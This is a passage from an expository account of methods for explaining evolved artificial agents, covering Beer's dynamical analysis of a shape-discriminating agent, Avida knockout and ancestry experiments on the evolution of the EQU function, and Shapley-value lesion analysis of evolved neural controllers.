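The whole system has 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Beer tried various three-variable plots and found that the one combining the two positions with the output of one interneuron was clearest. Each trial appears as a curve, or trajectory, through this space. Trajectories that start with the object on the left form one bundle, those that start with it on the right form another, and the bundles cross as the agent scans. When the object is a circle, the bundles cross three times and then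 merge at the midline, where the agent stays.

As the object gets wider, the same pattern happens earlier in the fall. The bundles then no longer meet at the fourth crossing, and the agent avoids the object. At a width of about 40 they meet at the third crossing, which explains the odd catches. Beer reasoned that still wider objects should make the bundles meet at the second crossing and then at the first. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both meetings.

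| Width at which catches occur | Crossing at which the bundles meet |
|---|---|
| up to about 33 | fourth |
| around 40 | third |
| about 48 to 54 | second |
| from about 59 | first |

The trajectories don't explain why the agent scans or why width changes the timing. To find out, Beer analysed the agent separately from its environment. He held an object at a fixed position in the agent's field of view, so that the sensory input stayed constant, and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually move. He repeated this for every position to produce a map for each shape. The agent moves to centre the object in some zones of the map, moves away from it in others, and stops in a zone on the midline.

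In a real trial the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond. To study the two halves of the system together, Beer laid the actual trajectories over the map. A centring zone draws the agent towards a circle, but its neurons lag behind their changing input, so it overshoots into the centring zone on the other side, which turns it back. This repeated overshooting produces the scanning. Eventually the circle enters the stop zone when the agent's neurons have too little momentum left to carry it on, and the agent catches the circle. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, which reduces the lag, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

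The maps also show why width matters. The zones' edges lie where the object just touches a ray, and a wider object touches the rays from higher up. A diamond's avoidance zones are therefore larger and begin earlier in the fall, so they push the agent away before it reaches the stop zone. Beer could use the height of the stop zone to calculate fairly accurately the widths at which the extra catches should begin.

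Beer turned to individual neurons only after this. The stop zone exists because inhibition outweighs excitation when the object covers the five central rays or all seven. The last scan across a circle ends early because interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts off interneuron 9, which had been driving the movement. Beer predicted that without this connection the agent would move straight through the stop zone. When he disabled it just as the circle entered the zone, the agent avoided the circle.

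This last step assigns roles to neurons, but each role depends on the point in the behaviour. Interneuron 9 is active in several scans, and its early shutdown affects the catch only in the last one. Permanently removing interneuron 10 lowered performance on diamonds by only 0.2 percentage points and on circles from 95% to 89%, so a neuron with almost no effect most of the time still mattered at one point in the behaviour.

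### When the agent decides

To find when the agent decided, Beer changed a circle into a diamond, or a diamond into a circle, at different times during the shape's fall. If the agent still responded to the original shape, he counted it as committed.

Beer concluded that the agent makes no stable decision until the movement that expresses it is almost complete. With circles, the agent was uncommitted at first, mostly committed to catching during the first scan, and uncommitted again in later scans except when it reversed direction. Its commitment largely held only around the final reversal. With diamonds, it was fairly committed from the time it paused, but even then it sometimes wavered. The maps explain the wavering. Changing the shape replaces one map with another, and what happens next depends on the object's position and the neurons' state at that instant.

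The philosopher Andy Clark objected to Beer's criterion in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. He points out that a person can decide firmly and later change their mind, so a choice that can be reversed may still be a decision. Beer's test can't distinguish an agent that hasn't decided from one that has decided but responds to new evidence. It does establish that the agent's sensitivity to a change of shape rises and falls during the trial, which would be hard to explain by locating the decision in one neuron at one time.

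Beer also drew a broader conclusion about representation, the idea that something inside an agent stands for something outside it. In his view, the network alone doesn't "know" the difference between a circle and a diamond. He found no circle or corner detectors, and no combination of interneurons that stood for width. The network's response to a shape also depends on how the object falls. If an object hangs motionless 75 units away, the agent centres a circle and avoids a diamond, but at 50 units it does the reverse. However, Beer didn't measure how much information the interneurons carried about width, so he could easily have missed a code spread over several neurons.

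### Bits and trajectories in the same agent

Beer and Paul Williams made that kind of measurement on agents with a different task, which Beer outlines in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*. Two objects fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the second arrives, so the agent has to retain some trace of its size. Some agents evolved to do this largely without their bodies, while others relied on them heavily. An agent could, for example, store the first object's size in the position it moves to, and a researcher who examined only its neurons would miss that.

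Beer and Williams (2015), in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, applied both information theory and dynamical systems theory to this task. For the informational account, they compared many trials with objects of different sizes and calculated the mutual information between a neuron's state and the size of the first object at each moment. This let them trace the information from neuron to neuron and see where it remained after the first object had gone. They also measured when a neuron carried information about which of the two objects was larger.

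To explain the network's dynamics, they treated the sensory input at each instant as if it were fixed, as in the circle and diamond study. Early in the second object's fall, the network has one attractor, and all trajectories move towards it. Later, a bifurcation produces two attractors, and the network's state moves towards one in trials that end in a catch and the other in trials that end in avoidance. The attractors keep shifting as the object falls, partly because of the agent's own movements, so the network's state keeps moving towards a changing position.

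The informational and dynamical accounts agree in one respect, since one neuron carried the most information about relative size when the trajectories for catching and avoiding were furthest apart. But each account also contains something the other lacks, as the single neuron with two resting states illustrates. If it receives long and short pulses equally often, its state afterwards carries one bit of information about pulse length. That measurement locates the memory but doesn't explain what maintains it or why the dividing line is a pulse of three time units. The equation explains both, because the neuron settles into one resting state or the other depending on whether its state has passed the unstable point at 4 when the pulse ends.

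Suppose next that every pulse is long. The neuron works as before and ends at 7.83 every time, but its state now carries zero bits of information about the pulse, because the pulse was never uncertain. Mutual information depends on the whole set of trials, while a trajectory describes a single trial. So the informational and dynamical accounts don't conflict, and neither is a simplified version of the other. Beer describes them as two mathematical lenses, and says researchers should ask what each explains and how the explanations connect, instead of which is right.

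### Small networks, one at a time

This agreement between methods may depend on the size of the system. *Counting with Cilia*, which discusses the study by Beer and Williams, attributes their result to choosing an agent complex enough to be interesting and simple enough to analyse in fine detail. Beer concedes that nobody can fully visualise even the 16 variables of the circle and diamond agent. But he argues that the agent visits only a tiny part of its state space, so a few well-chosen variables can be enough, and that many of the mathematical tools don't require a picture. Plotting a few variables worked for 14 neurons, but he found the useful plot by trying several, which becomes less practical as the number of possible plots grows. He expected researchers to need new ways to reduce the number of variables.

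He also compares his agents to the frictionless planes of early physics, which clarified the idea of motion without describing any real surface. This is a good defence of using small models to develop concepts, but it doesn't help someone who has evolved a large network and wants to know how it works.

A second difficulty is that the results describe only one agent. Beer acknowledges that nobody had compared his circle and diamond agent with others evolved for the same task. *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student paper by Fitzpatrick at MIT, separately analyses another agent evolved in Beer's setup. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher had generalised about evolved walking circuits, but only after studying many successful ones in detail.

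Beer's later work on bifurcations examines how the behaviour of these networks depends on their parameters in general. Knowing this would save researchers from having to start afresh with each network. By 2021 he had worked out the bifurcation conditions in detail for networks of one to four neurons. The number of cases grows quickly, however, because one condition can correspond to as many as 2ⁿ separate surfaces in the space of possible inputs to n neurons, which means up to 16 for four neurons and 16,384 for fourteen.

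Critics have also asked whether plotting trajectories explains behaviour or only redescribes it. Beer raised this question himself and called his account of the crossing bundles mainly descriptive, so he went on to separate the agent from its environment and then to examine the neurons. Those steps produced predictions about interventions, including the disabled connection, that a description of past trials wouldn't have supplied. Zednik (2011) argues that Beer's analysis is a mechanistic explanation because it breaks the system down into parts and their activities. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, also think Beer's models can explain behaviour, but they attribute this to the dynamics.

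Clark's worry is harder to answer. He imagines a child who plays the circle and diamond game and makes a move she knows is wrong. He suspects that a researcher explaining her behaviour would have to distinguish states that affect what she believes from states that only affect how her hand moves, and that an analysis that treats every variable alike could miss this distinction. Beer's agent has no such gap between judgement and action, so studying it can't show whether the method could explain one.

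Researchers can sometimes work out what a network computes from its trajectories. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells signalled edible food, and to relearn it whenever the rule reversed. They first held the inputs of a successful three-neuron network constant to find its attractors. Then they recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. The recorded states fell into separate clusters. The researchers treated each cluster as one state and noted which signals led from one to the next, which gave them a finite state machine. It has one cycle for each version of the food rule, and punishment moves the network from one cycle to the other.

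A programmer could read that list as an algorithm for the task, but Phattanasri and colleagues stress that it only summarises the network's normal operation. If a smell lasts much longer than usual, for example, the network's state may end up between clusters. The list has no entry for such a state, so only the equations can predict what the agent will do.

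## 2000–2003: knocking out every instruction and tracing ancestry in Avida

An Avida genome has a limited number of positions and a limited instruction alphabet, so a computer can test every possible substitution of a single instruction. This isn't possible for a neural network, whose weights can take any value. Between 2000 and 2003, Adami, Ofria, Lenski and their colleagues tested Avida genomes exhaustively, first to measure how much of a genome matters and then to find which instructions each logic function depends on. They then used Avida's ancestry records to find when those instructions had appeared.

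### How much of a genome matters

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, define the complexity of a genome as its length minus the summed entropy of its sites:

C = ℓ − Σ H(i)

Here ℓ is the number of instructions and H(i) is the entropy of site i in a population that has adapted to its environment. The logarithms use the size of the alphabet as their base, so a site's entropy lies between 0 and 1, and C comes out in instructions instead of bits. With an alphabet of 26, and assuming that all the instructions a site tolerates are equally common there, three sites might look like this:

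| Instructions the site tolerates | Entropy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log₂₆ 1 = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | log₂₆ 2 ≈ 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 26 | log₂₆ 26 = 1 | 0 |

Together the three sites contain 1.79 instructions' worth of information, or about 8.4 bits.

Adami and colleagues worked with genomes of exactly 100 instructions, drawn from an alphabet of 28, and estimated the entropy of each site in two ways. They counted how often each instruction occurred there in a population of 3,600 organisms. They also took a single genome, tried every substitution at each site, and counted those that did no significant harm. The population counts can mislead soon after a beneficial mutation, because almost every organism then descends from one recent ancestor. Sites that would tolerate any instruction look fixed until new mutations accumulate.

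The researchers describe the result as information about the environment. Selection keeps a site constant only if changes to it make the organism less successful where it lives. Their example is *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like illness. Its genome contains almost a million base pairs of information in a nasal passage, but close to none almost everywhere else, because the bacterium can't survive there. Similarly, if an Avida environment stopped rewarding EQU, any instructions that served only EQU would become neutral, and the genome's measured complexity would fall even though its code hadn't changed.

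But the measure doesn't reveal what the information is for. A site in the copy loop and a site in a logic function each count as 1 if they tolerate only one instruction. Comparing genomes can show where new code is, but someone would still have to run the code to learn what it does. Adami and colleagues compared a genome from generation 2,991 with one from generation 3,194, just before and after a large improvement in fitness. Entropy had dropped sharply at the sites of the new code, and the genome had gained about six instructions' worth of information.

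### When sites depend on each other

Adding up the information at each site assumes the sites are independent. Epistasis can make the total too low or too high. For example, if two sites hold copies of the same instruction and the organism needs only one, each site tolerates all 26 instructions while the other is intact, so the sum is zero. But only 51 of the 676 possible pairs contain a working copy, so the correct figure is 2 − log₂₆ 51, or 0.79.

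Suppose two sites hold nops that must match for a jump to work. Changing either one alone breaks the jump, so the sum gives 2. But three pairs match, so the correct figure is 2 − log₂₆ 3, or 1.66. Standish warns of this kind of error in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, where a site that looks fixed becomes free to vary once another site has changed.

To estimate the effect of epistasis, Adami and colleagues rewrote up to eight randomly chosen sites at once and measured the fraction of the resulting genomes that were at least as fit as the original. If the sites were independent, this fraction would shrink by the same factor with each extra site. They fitted the formula

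w(n) = D^(−αn^β)

where w(n) is the fraction for n sites, D is the size of the alphabet, and α measures how sensitive the genome is to a single change. If harmful mutations don't interact on average, β equals 1. In the earlier genome β was 0.988, so combined mutations did slightly less damage than independent ones would have done. Extending the formula to all 100 sites gives C = αℓ^β, which is 49.4 instructions for this genome. With β equal to 1 it would be 52.2.

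The gain between the two genomes fell from 6.4 to 5.7 instructions when the calculation allowed for epistasis. It fell much further, to 3.0, when the researchers left out mutants that were fitter than the original. The correction for epistasis is small, but β is an average over the genome and could hide strong interactions between particular sites. The formula also extrapolates from eight changes to a hundred.

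Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, made a similar count for Tierra, where organisms run one another's code and so are part of one another's environment. He treated two genomes as equivalent if they behaved identically in encounters with a set of representative organisms. Ray's 80-instruction ancestor had 62 sites where any substitution changed its behaviour. An estimate that also explored combinations of changes put the ancestor's information content at about 70 instructions.

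For the 26 types of organism Standish analysed, the fuller estimates were never more than 58% higher than the simple counts. They took nearly eight years of processor time, while the simple counts took three hours. The longest organisms in the run had 526 instructions, but Standish found no growth in complexity. One organism with 397 instructions contained only about 34 instructions' worth of information.

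### A table of instructions and functions

To find out what each instruction is for, a researcher has to record which functions disappear without it, as well as any loss of fitness. Lenski and colleagues did this in their 2003 study of EQU, the bitwise equality function, which is the hardest of the nine that Avida rewards. This is one way to compute it from inputs A and B with the minimum of five nand operations:

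| Step | Operation | Output for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | NAND |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | OR_N |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | OR_N |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | XOR |
| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | EQU |

A program that outputs every result along the way earns the rewards for NAND, OR_N and XOR as well as EQU. Suppose somebody knocks out one step at a time, and that a missing step leaves nothing for later steps to use. The results form a knockout table:

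| Step removed | NAND | OR_N | XOR | EQU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| 2 | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| 3 | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| 4 | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| 5 | kept | kept | kept | lost |

A row shows everything that depends on one step, and a column shows every step that a function seems to depend on. The column for EQU correctly includes all five steps. The column for OR_N includes only step 1, although OR_N also requires either step 2 or step 3. Removing just one of those two has no effect on OR_N because the other remains.

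Lenski and colleagues built a table like this for the first organism to perform EQU in the population they studied most closely. They knocked out each of its 60 instructions in turn and recorded whether the organism could still replicate and which functions it still performed. EQU disappeared in 35 of the 60 cases. Of these 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions, and three were essential for replication.

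Eight of the 35 instructions needed for EQU came unchanged from the ancestor. The other 27 arose by mutation, and 26 of those were in place before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. The final mutation added the one missing instruction, but removing any of the other 34 would also have destroyed EQU.

Huang (2005), in *Analyzing Biological Complexity with Digital Organisms*, reached a similar conclusion from the entropy of individual sites. In 24 populations that evolved EQU, the total information in the genome rose only slightly when the function appeared. Most of the information behind EQU also served existing functions, or had served functions that the organism lost when EQU appeared. Huang's method measures the information at each site separately and adds it up, so it has the same difficulty with epistasis as the original measure.

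### The harmful mutation before EQU

The most abundant organism at the end of this run was 344 steps from the ancestor, where a step is a generation in which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. EQU appeared at step 111. Lenski and colleagues identified every mutation on the line of descent and measured its effect on fitness.

| Steps | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
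| 1 to 111 | 45 | 48 | 18 |
| 112 to 344 | 62 | 132 | 39 |

Thirteen of the 45 beneficial steps up to EQU gave the organism a function that its parent lacked. In six of those thirteen, the organism gained a more complex function but lost a simpler one.

Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these two disrupted replication, and the next mutation, at a distant site, repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the ability to compute NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and the mutation that produced EQU arose in the next step.

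The reward table explains why this lineage survived. Losing NAND halved the organism's speed. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplied the speed by 32, but also destroyed AND, which divided it by 4. After both steps, the organism received four times as much processor time as before.

The loss of NAND might still have been a coincidence. In an asexual population, a harmful mutation can spread because a very beneficial one happens to follow it in the same genome, which biologists call hitchhiking. Alternatively, the second mutation might have produced EQU only because the first had already occurred. To test this, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that performed EQU and reversed only the mutation from step 110. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation that destroyed NAND was essential to how it had performed EQU.

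Reversing the mutation restores the earlier instruction, which tests whether EQU depends on the change. A knockout at the same site could not have shown this, because it tests whether EQU depends on having a suitable instruction there. If the old and new instructions both worked in EQU, a knockout would destroy the function but a reversal would not.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, find the harmful steps less surprising than Lenski and colleagues did. In a population of only 3,600, some harmful mutations spread by chance, and others spread alongside beneficial ones. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s lasts for about 1/s generations, so a second mutation has about two generations to rescue one that halves fitness. If the first mutation arises at rate μ₁ and the second at rate μ₂, successful pairs arise at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/s, compared with μ₁ for a single beneficial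 mutation. Avida's mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction is high enough for such pairs to matter, but most living organisms have much lower rates at each site.

This criticism limits what the result implies for biology, but it doesn't weaken the reversal test. It is a good reason to run the test, since a harmful mutation that appears just before a new function may have contributed nothing to that function.

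### Running the history again

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations under the same conditions, and 23 of them evolved EQU. Sixteen mutations in the right places, together with three instructions that the ancestor already had, would have been enough, but the lineages took between 51 and 721 steps. The final step was a single mutation in 19 populations and a double mutation in four. These mutations included substitutions, insertions, deletions and a small duplication.

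The parents of the first EQU organisms performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing from at least one parent, so no single one was necessary for EQU to evolve. In five of the 23 populations, the step just before EQU was harmful. Reversing it destroyed EQU in three of them, including the population described above, and left EQU intact in the other two.

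Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested the long-term importance of harmful mutations by preventing them. Populations that could accumulate harmful mutations ended with significantly higher fitness than those that could not. Much higher or lower mutation rates reduced or removed this advantage, which fits Barton and Zuidema's point that the result depends on the mutation rate.

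Lenski and colleagues also changed the rewards to find out whether EQU depended on selection for simpler functions.

| Functions with a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| all nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| all except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments with ten populations in each, and EQU evolved at least once in every environment. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain why all 50 populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU. A shortage of attempts doesn't explain it either. These populations had smaller genomes and reproduced faster, so they tried an average of 21.5 million genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward.

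The simplest explanation is that EQU has to be built from simpler functions, but several different sets of them will work. Without a reward for any simpler function, selection doesn't preserve the intermediate code for long enough. The experiment tested rewarding at least six of the eight simpler functions and rewarding none, but nothing in between, so it doesn't establish how many are necessary. A success rate of a few per cent could also produce no successes in 50 runs.

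### What an instruction does and why it spread

Of the 35 instructions that EQU needs, 27 arose by mutation, and 26 of those were in the genome before EQU existed. Selection for EQU therefore can't have been the original reason they spread, whereas the essential parts of an engineered machine were usually put there for the machine's purpose. Some of the instructions spread because they improved a simpler function or replication, while others were neutral or harmful when they arose. Once the organism could perform EQU, selection for it helped preserve all 35, because offspring that lost the function reproduced much more slowly.

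An instruction's current use and its history therefore require separate experiments:

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does EQU depend on this instruction now? | knock it out |
| Did the instruction help when it first appeared? | compare the fitness of parent and offspring at that step |
| Does EQU depend on an earlier mutation? | reverse the mutation in the later organism |
| Does the evolution of EQU depend on selection for simpler functions? | stop rewarding them and evolve new populations |
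| Did a mutation make EQU more likely to evolve? | restart evolution many times from just before and just after it |

Lenski and colleagues did all of these except the last. Reversing the mutation at step 110 showed that this organism's version of EQU depended on that mutation. The parent, which still had NAND, might have been just as likely to evolve EQU by another route.

*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) explains how to measure that likelihood. Researchers restart evolution many times from successive points in a population's history and count how often the trait evolves. If that rate jumps from one ancestor to the next, the mutation between them made the trait more likely. Restarting from every ancestor in a long lineage would take too long, so researchers begin with widely spaced points, then restart from more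 points within the intervals where the rate changes most.

In one Avida lineage that evolved associative learning, a harmful mutation 26 steps before the trait appeared raised the chance that learning would evolve by 64 percentage points. A researcher who reversed only the last one or two mutations would not have tested this one.

Experiments on an organism's descendants can also show whether functions that share instructions can evolve separately. Even if a knockout table shows that every instruction behind OR is also essential for EQU, a descendant may be able to perform EQU without OR. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* tested organisms with this kind of overlap in environments that rewarded one function and punished the other. With 100 populations in each environment, evolution usually separated the functions. The overlap was a feature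 of those particular programs, and partly a result of which simple functions had evolved first.

### Using ancestry on a larger scale

Researchers later used lines of descent to explain other digital organisms, including one that counts its steps. But examining every mutation is slow, and a complete record of many lineages is hard to take in. In *Interpreting the Tape of Life* (2020), Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues proposed a standard set of measurements that summarise such a record.

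Researchers can treat a lineage as a sequence of states, which they can define in different ways. In one example, a lineage of eight generations contains four successive genotypes but only three successive phenotypes. Researchers can then count the states, the mutations of each kind, and the changes of phenotype, and compare the number of changes with the number of different phenotypes. One Avida environment alternated between rewarding NAND while penalizing NOT and doing the reverse. The successful lineages changed phenotype very often but had few different phenotypes, which showed that they were switching back and forth.

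Other measurements describe the family tree of a whole population. For example, if the population's most recent common ancestor lived long ago, several types of organism have probably coexisted since then, and a single line of descent can't represent them all. These measurements help researchers find interesting events among thousands of generations, but researchers still need an experiment, such as a reversal, to show that a mechanism depends on one of those events.

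All such work requires reliable records, and Tierra's were less useful than they appeared. In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, Standish drew family trees from its archive and found loops and many disconnected pieces. Tierra had reused the labels of genotypes it hadn't saved, so the recorded name of a parent could refer to the wrong organism. Saving every genotype solved the problem. Anyone tracing the ancestors of Ray's unrolled loop through an incomplete archive could have identified the wrong ones.

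Saving the full record becomes impractical in very large simulations. According to *Trust, but Verify* (2026), some involve more than a quadrillion replications, so researchers have to estimate the family tree from partial data. In *Hereditary Stratigraphy*, Moreno, Dolson and Ofria do this by adding annotations to each genome. Offspring inherit the annotations, and researchers later compare them to infer how organisms are related. This can recover the shape of a family tree, but not the kind of mutation-by-mutation record that made it possible to test step 110.

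### Seventeen instructions for a nineteen-instruction job

Lenski and colleagues made knockout tables for the first EQU organism in each of the 23 populations. The number of instructions that EQU seemed to depend on ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest figure was odd because the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. They hadn't proved that a shorter one was impossible, so evolution might have found one.

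On closer examination, they found that the organism's genome was partly redundant, so the knockout table had left out part of the mechanism, as it does with steps 2 and 3 for OR_N in the example above. The mechanism used more than 17 instructions, so evolution had not necessarily found a shorter program.

Lenski and colleagues therefore regard all their counts as minimum estimates, including the 35 instructions in the organism they studied most closely. This error was noticeable because 17 is less than 19. If another organism used 33 instructions and its table listed only 28, the number would not look wrong, and finding the other five would require knocking out several instructions at once.

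## 2003–2024: redundant parts and lesions of several parts at once

Single knockouts missed part of the mechanism in the organism whose EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, because some of its code was redundant. They can also make a part look vital when it isn't. Suppose one part of a network produces a harmful signal and another part only cancels it. Removing just the second part ruins the network's performance, but removing both does no harm.

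Removing parts in combination can expose both errors, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra part, reaching about 10¹⁸ for a genome of 60 instructions. Researchers also need a way to turn thousands of results into a statement about each part. From about 2000, Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel-Aviv University worked on both problems, using simulated agents with evolved neural networks.

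### Agents that look for food

The agents lived on a walled grid with poison scattered everywhere and food in one corner. They scored points for eating food and lost them for eating poison. Ruppin (2001) proposed using such agents to develop new tools for neuroscience. Researchers can lesion any combination of an agent's neurons and then restore them all, which is rarely possible with an animal.

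The group already understood these networks fairly well, so it could check a new method against what it knew. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* reports that the successful networks each had a "command neuron" that switched the network between very different modes of behaviour.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, gave each neuron i a contribution cᵢ and used the contributions to predict how well the agent would perform after any set of lesions:

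predicted performance = f(Σ mᵢcᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is lesioned, and f is a curve that never falls as its input rises. Their program starts with random contributions, fits the curve to the measured results, adjusts the contributions to suit the curve, and repeats the last two steps until the error stops shrinking.

They first tried this on a ten-neuron network they built by hand to be difficult. Single lesions did not reveal the importance of three neurons involved in redundant interactions. Looking for neurons whose activity matched the network's performance was no better, because it gave a high value to a neuron that had no influence on performance. The new method needed only 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations to identify all the neurons that mattered. Its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.9978 with the measured results.

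In three evolved agents the correlation was above 0.99, and the command neuron received a high value in all three. The motor neurons received values near zero in an agent that didn't use feedback from them, and higher values in two agents that did. These results agreed with the earlier analysis. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) also applied the approach to individual connections and found that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions could.

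But passing one sum of contributions through one curve can't describe every network. Suppose neurons A and B can substitute for each other, as can C and D, and the network needs at least one neuron from each pair. It works with only A and C or only B and D, but fails with only A and B or only C and D. The contributions in the two working cases have the same total as those in the two failing cases, so no rising curve can correctly predict all four results.

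### Dividing the credit

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which avoids this problem. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members.

In this case, the members are the parts of the network. For any set of parts S, v(S) is the performance when only those parts are intact. Imagine starting with every part lesioned and restoring the parts one at a time in some order. Each part receives credit for the change in performance when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

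γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of parts, R is an order, and S_R is the set of parts that return before part i in that order. No other way of dividing the credit satisfies all four of these axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | the values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every part lesioned |
| Symmetry | interchangeable parts receive equal values |
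| Null player | a part that never changes the performance receives zero |
| Additivity | if the score is the sum of two scores, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two scores |

In a network with two parts, A and B, either of which is enough, removing one alone has no effect. If both are removed and then restored one at a time, the first to return raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each part returns first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

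The same calculation works for two other simple networks:

| Network | Performance with neither, only A, only B, both | Loss if A alone is removed | Loss if B alone is removed | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both parts are necessary | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A cancels harm done by B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −½ |

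In the last network, B does harm only if it is restored before A, so its average credit is negative. Lesioning B alone could not have shown this.

A computer can test all 1,024 combinations of lesions for ten neurons, but a hundred connections have about 10³⁰, so researchers estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of lesion orders. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* developed this approach for larger controllers. Researchers can lesion the parts one after another in a random order and measure performance after each lesion. Each pass gives one estimate of every part's contribution, and the average over many passes approaches the Shapley value. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many passes.

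Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, consider this method suitable for networks of up to about 100 parts. They analysed stroke patients, whose lesions researchers can't choose, so they also had to train a model to predict the results for the missing combinations. With a simulated agent, researchers can test every combination in the sample.

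### A counter among a hundred connections

Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin made the food task harder in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*. An agent now had to stand still on a piece of food for an exact number of steps and close its mouth on the last one. They analysed an agent that had evolved to wait seven steps. Its ten neurons had 100 connections among them, and almost any might have been part of the counter.

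To separate counting from searching, the researchers lesioned connections only while the agent stood on food, and scored the agent by the share of the food it reached that it ate. The Shapley values identified a small group of connections among neurons 1, 4 and 7, with one more leading to neuron 3. This showed where to look, but the researchers still had to record the neurons' activity to find out how the agent counted.

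The food excites neuron 4, and neuron 4 excites neuron 7. Neuron 7 keeps 43% of its voltage from one step to the next and fires when the voltage passes 0.05. For example, a constant input of 0.03 would raise its voltage from zero to 0.030, 0.043, 0.048 and then 0.051, so it would fire on the fourth step. In the agent, the voltage builds up from step 3 and neuron 7 fires at step 6. This shuts off neuron 4 at step 7, which closes the mouth, and the agent eats. Neuron 4 had also been inhibiting the neuron for forward movement, so the agent then moves forward.

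The result of an analysis like this depends strongly on how the researchers disable a part. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues made neurons fire at random, at their usual average rate, instead of silencing them. Random firing destroys the timing of the signal but preserves its overall strength. In another test, they removed only a neuron's ability to carry voltage over from one step to the next. Carried-over voltage changed neuron 7's firing in only about 3% of the agent's steps, but because those were the steps that mattered, this ability contributed more to the agent's success in neuron 7 than in any other neuron.

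### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and multiple lesions on a network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. They first trained a separate network to compress each frame into six numbers. The evolved network received the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving, and chose among six actions. It had only 19 neurons and 51 connections.

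| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evolved network with its connection strengths shuffled | 129 |
| Random choice of actions | 148 |
| Evolved network receiving noise instead of the game | 175 |
| Evolved network | 337 |
| Human | 1,652 |

The researchers had chosen this network from 32 evolutionary runs because it scored 1,300 points during evolution, so the score must have been partly luck. Still, the control scores show that the network used its input from the game.

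They lesioned each neuron by cutting all its connections, and then cut each connection on its own. Every test consisted of 512 trials of 16 games. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other lesion, but cutting all 11 of neuron 0's connections, including that one, made almost no difference.

For the multiple lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. This produced about 70,000 combinations, each tested on 16 games. The two methods disagreed most about neuron 0 and an input neuron labelled −4:

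| Part | Lesioned alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | almost no effect | highest of any neuron |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | most damaging lesion | highest of any connection |
| Connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | almost no effect | strongly negative |

The negative value suggested that the input from neuron −4 did harm in some combinations. To find out why, the researchers looked at what the neurons did during a game. Neuron −4 excites neuron 0, the output for "no action", while neuron 0's inhibitory connection to itself keeps it quiet. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 becomes so active that it outcompetes the other outputs, especially neuron 4, the output for one of the actions the intact network chooses most often. The agent then does nothing for long periods and gets shot. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restores the agent's performance, because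 nothing is left to over-excite neuron 0.

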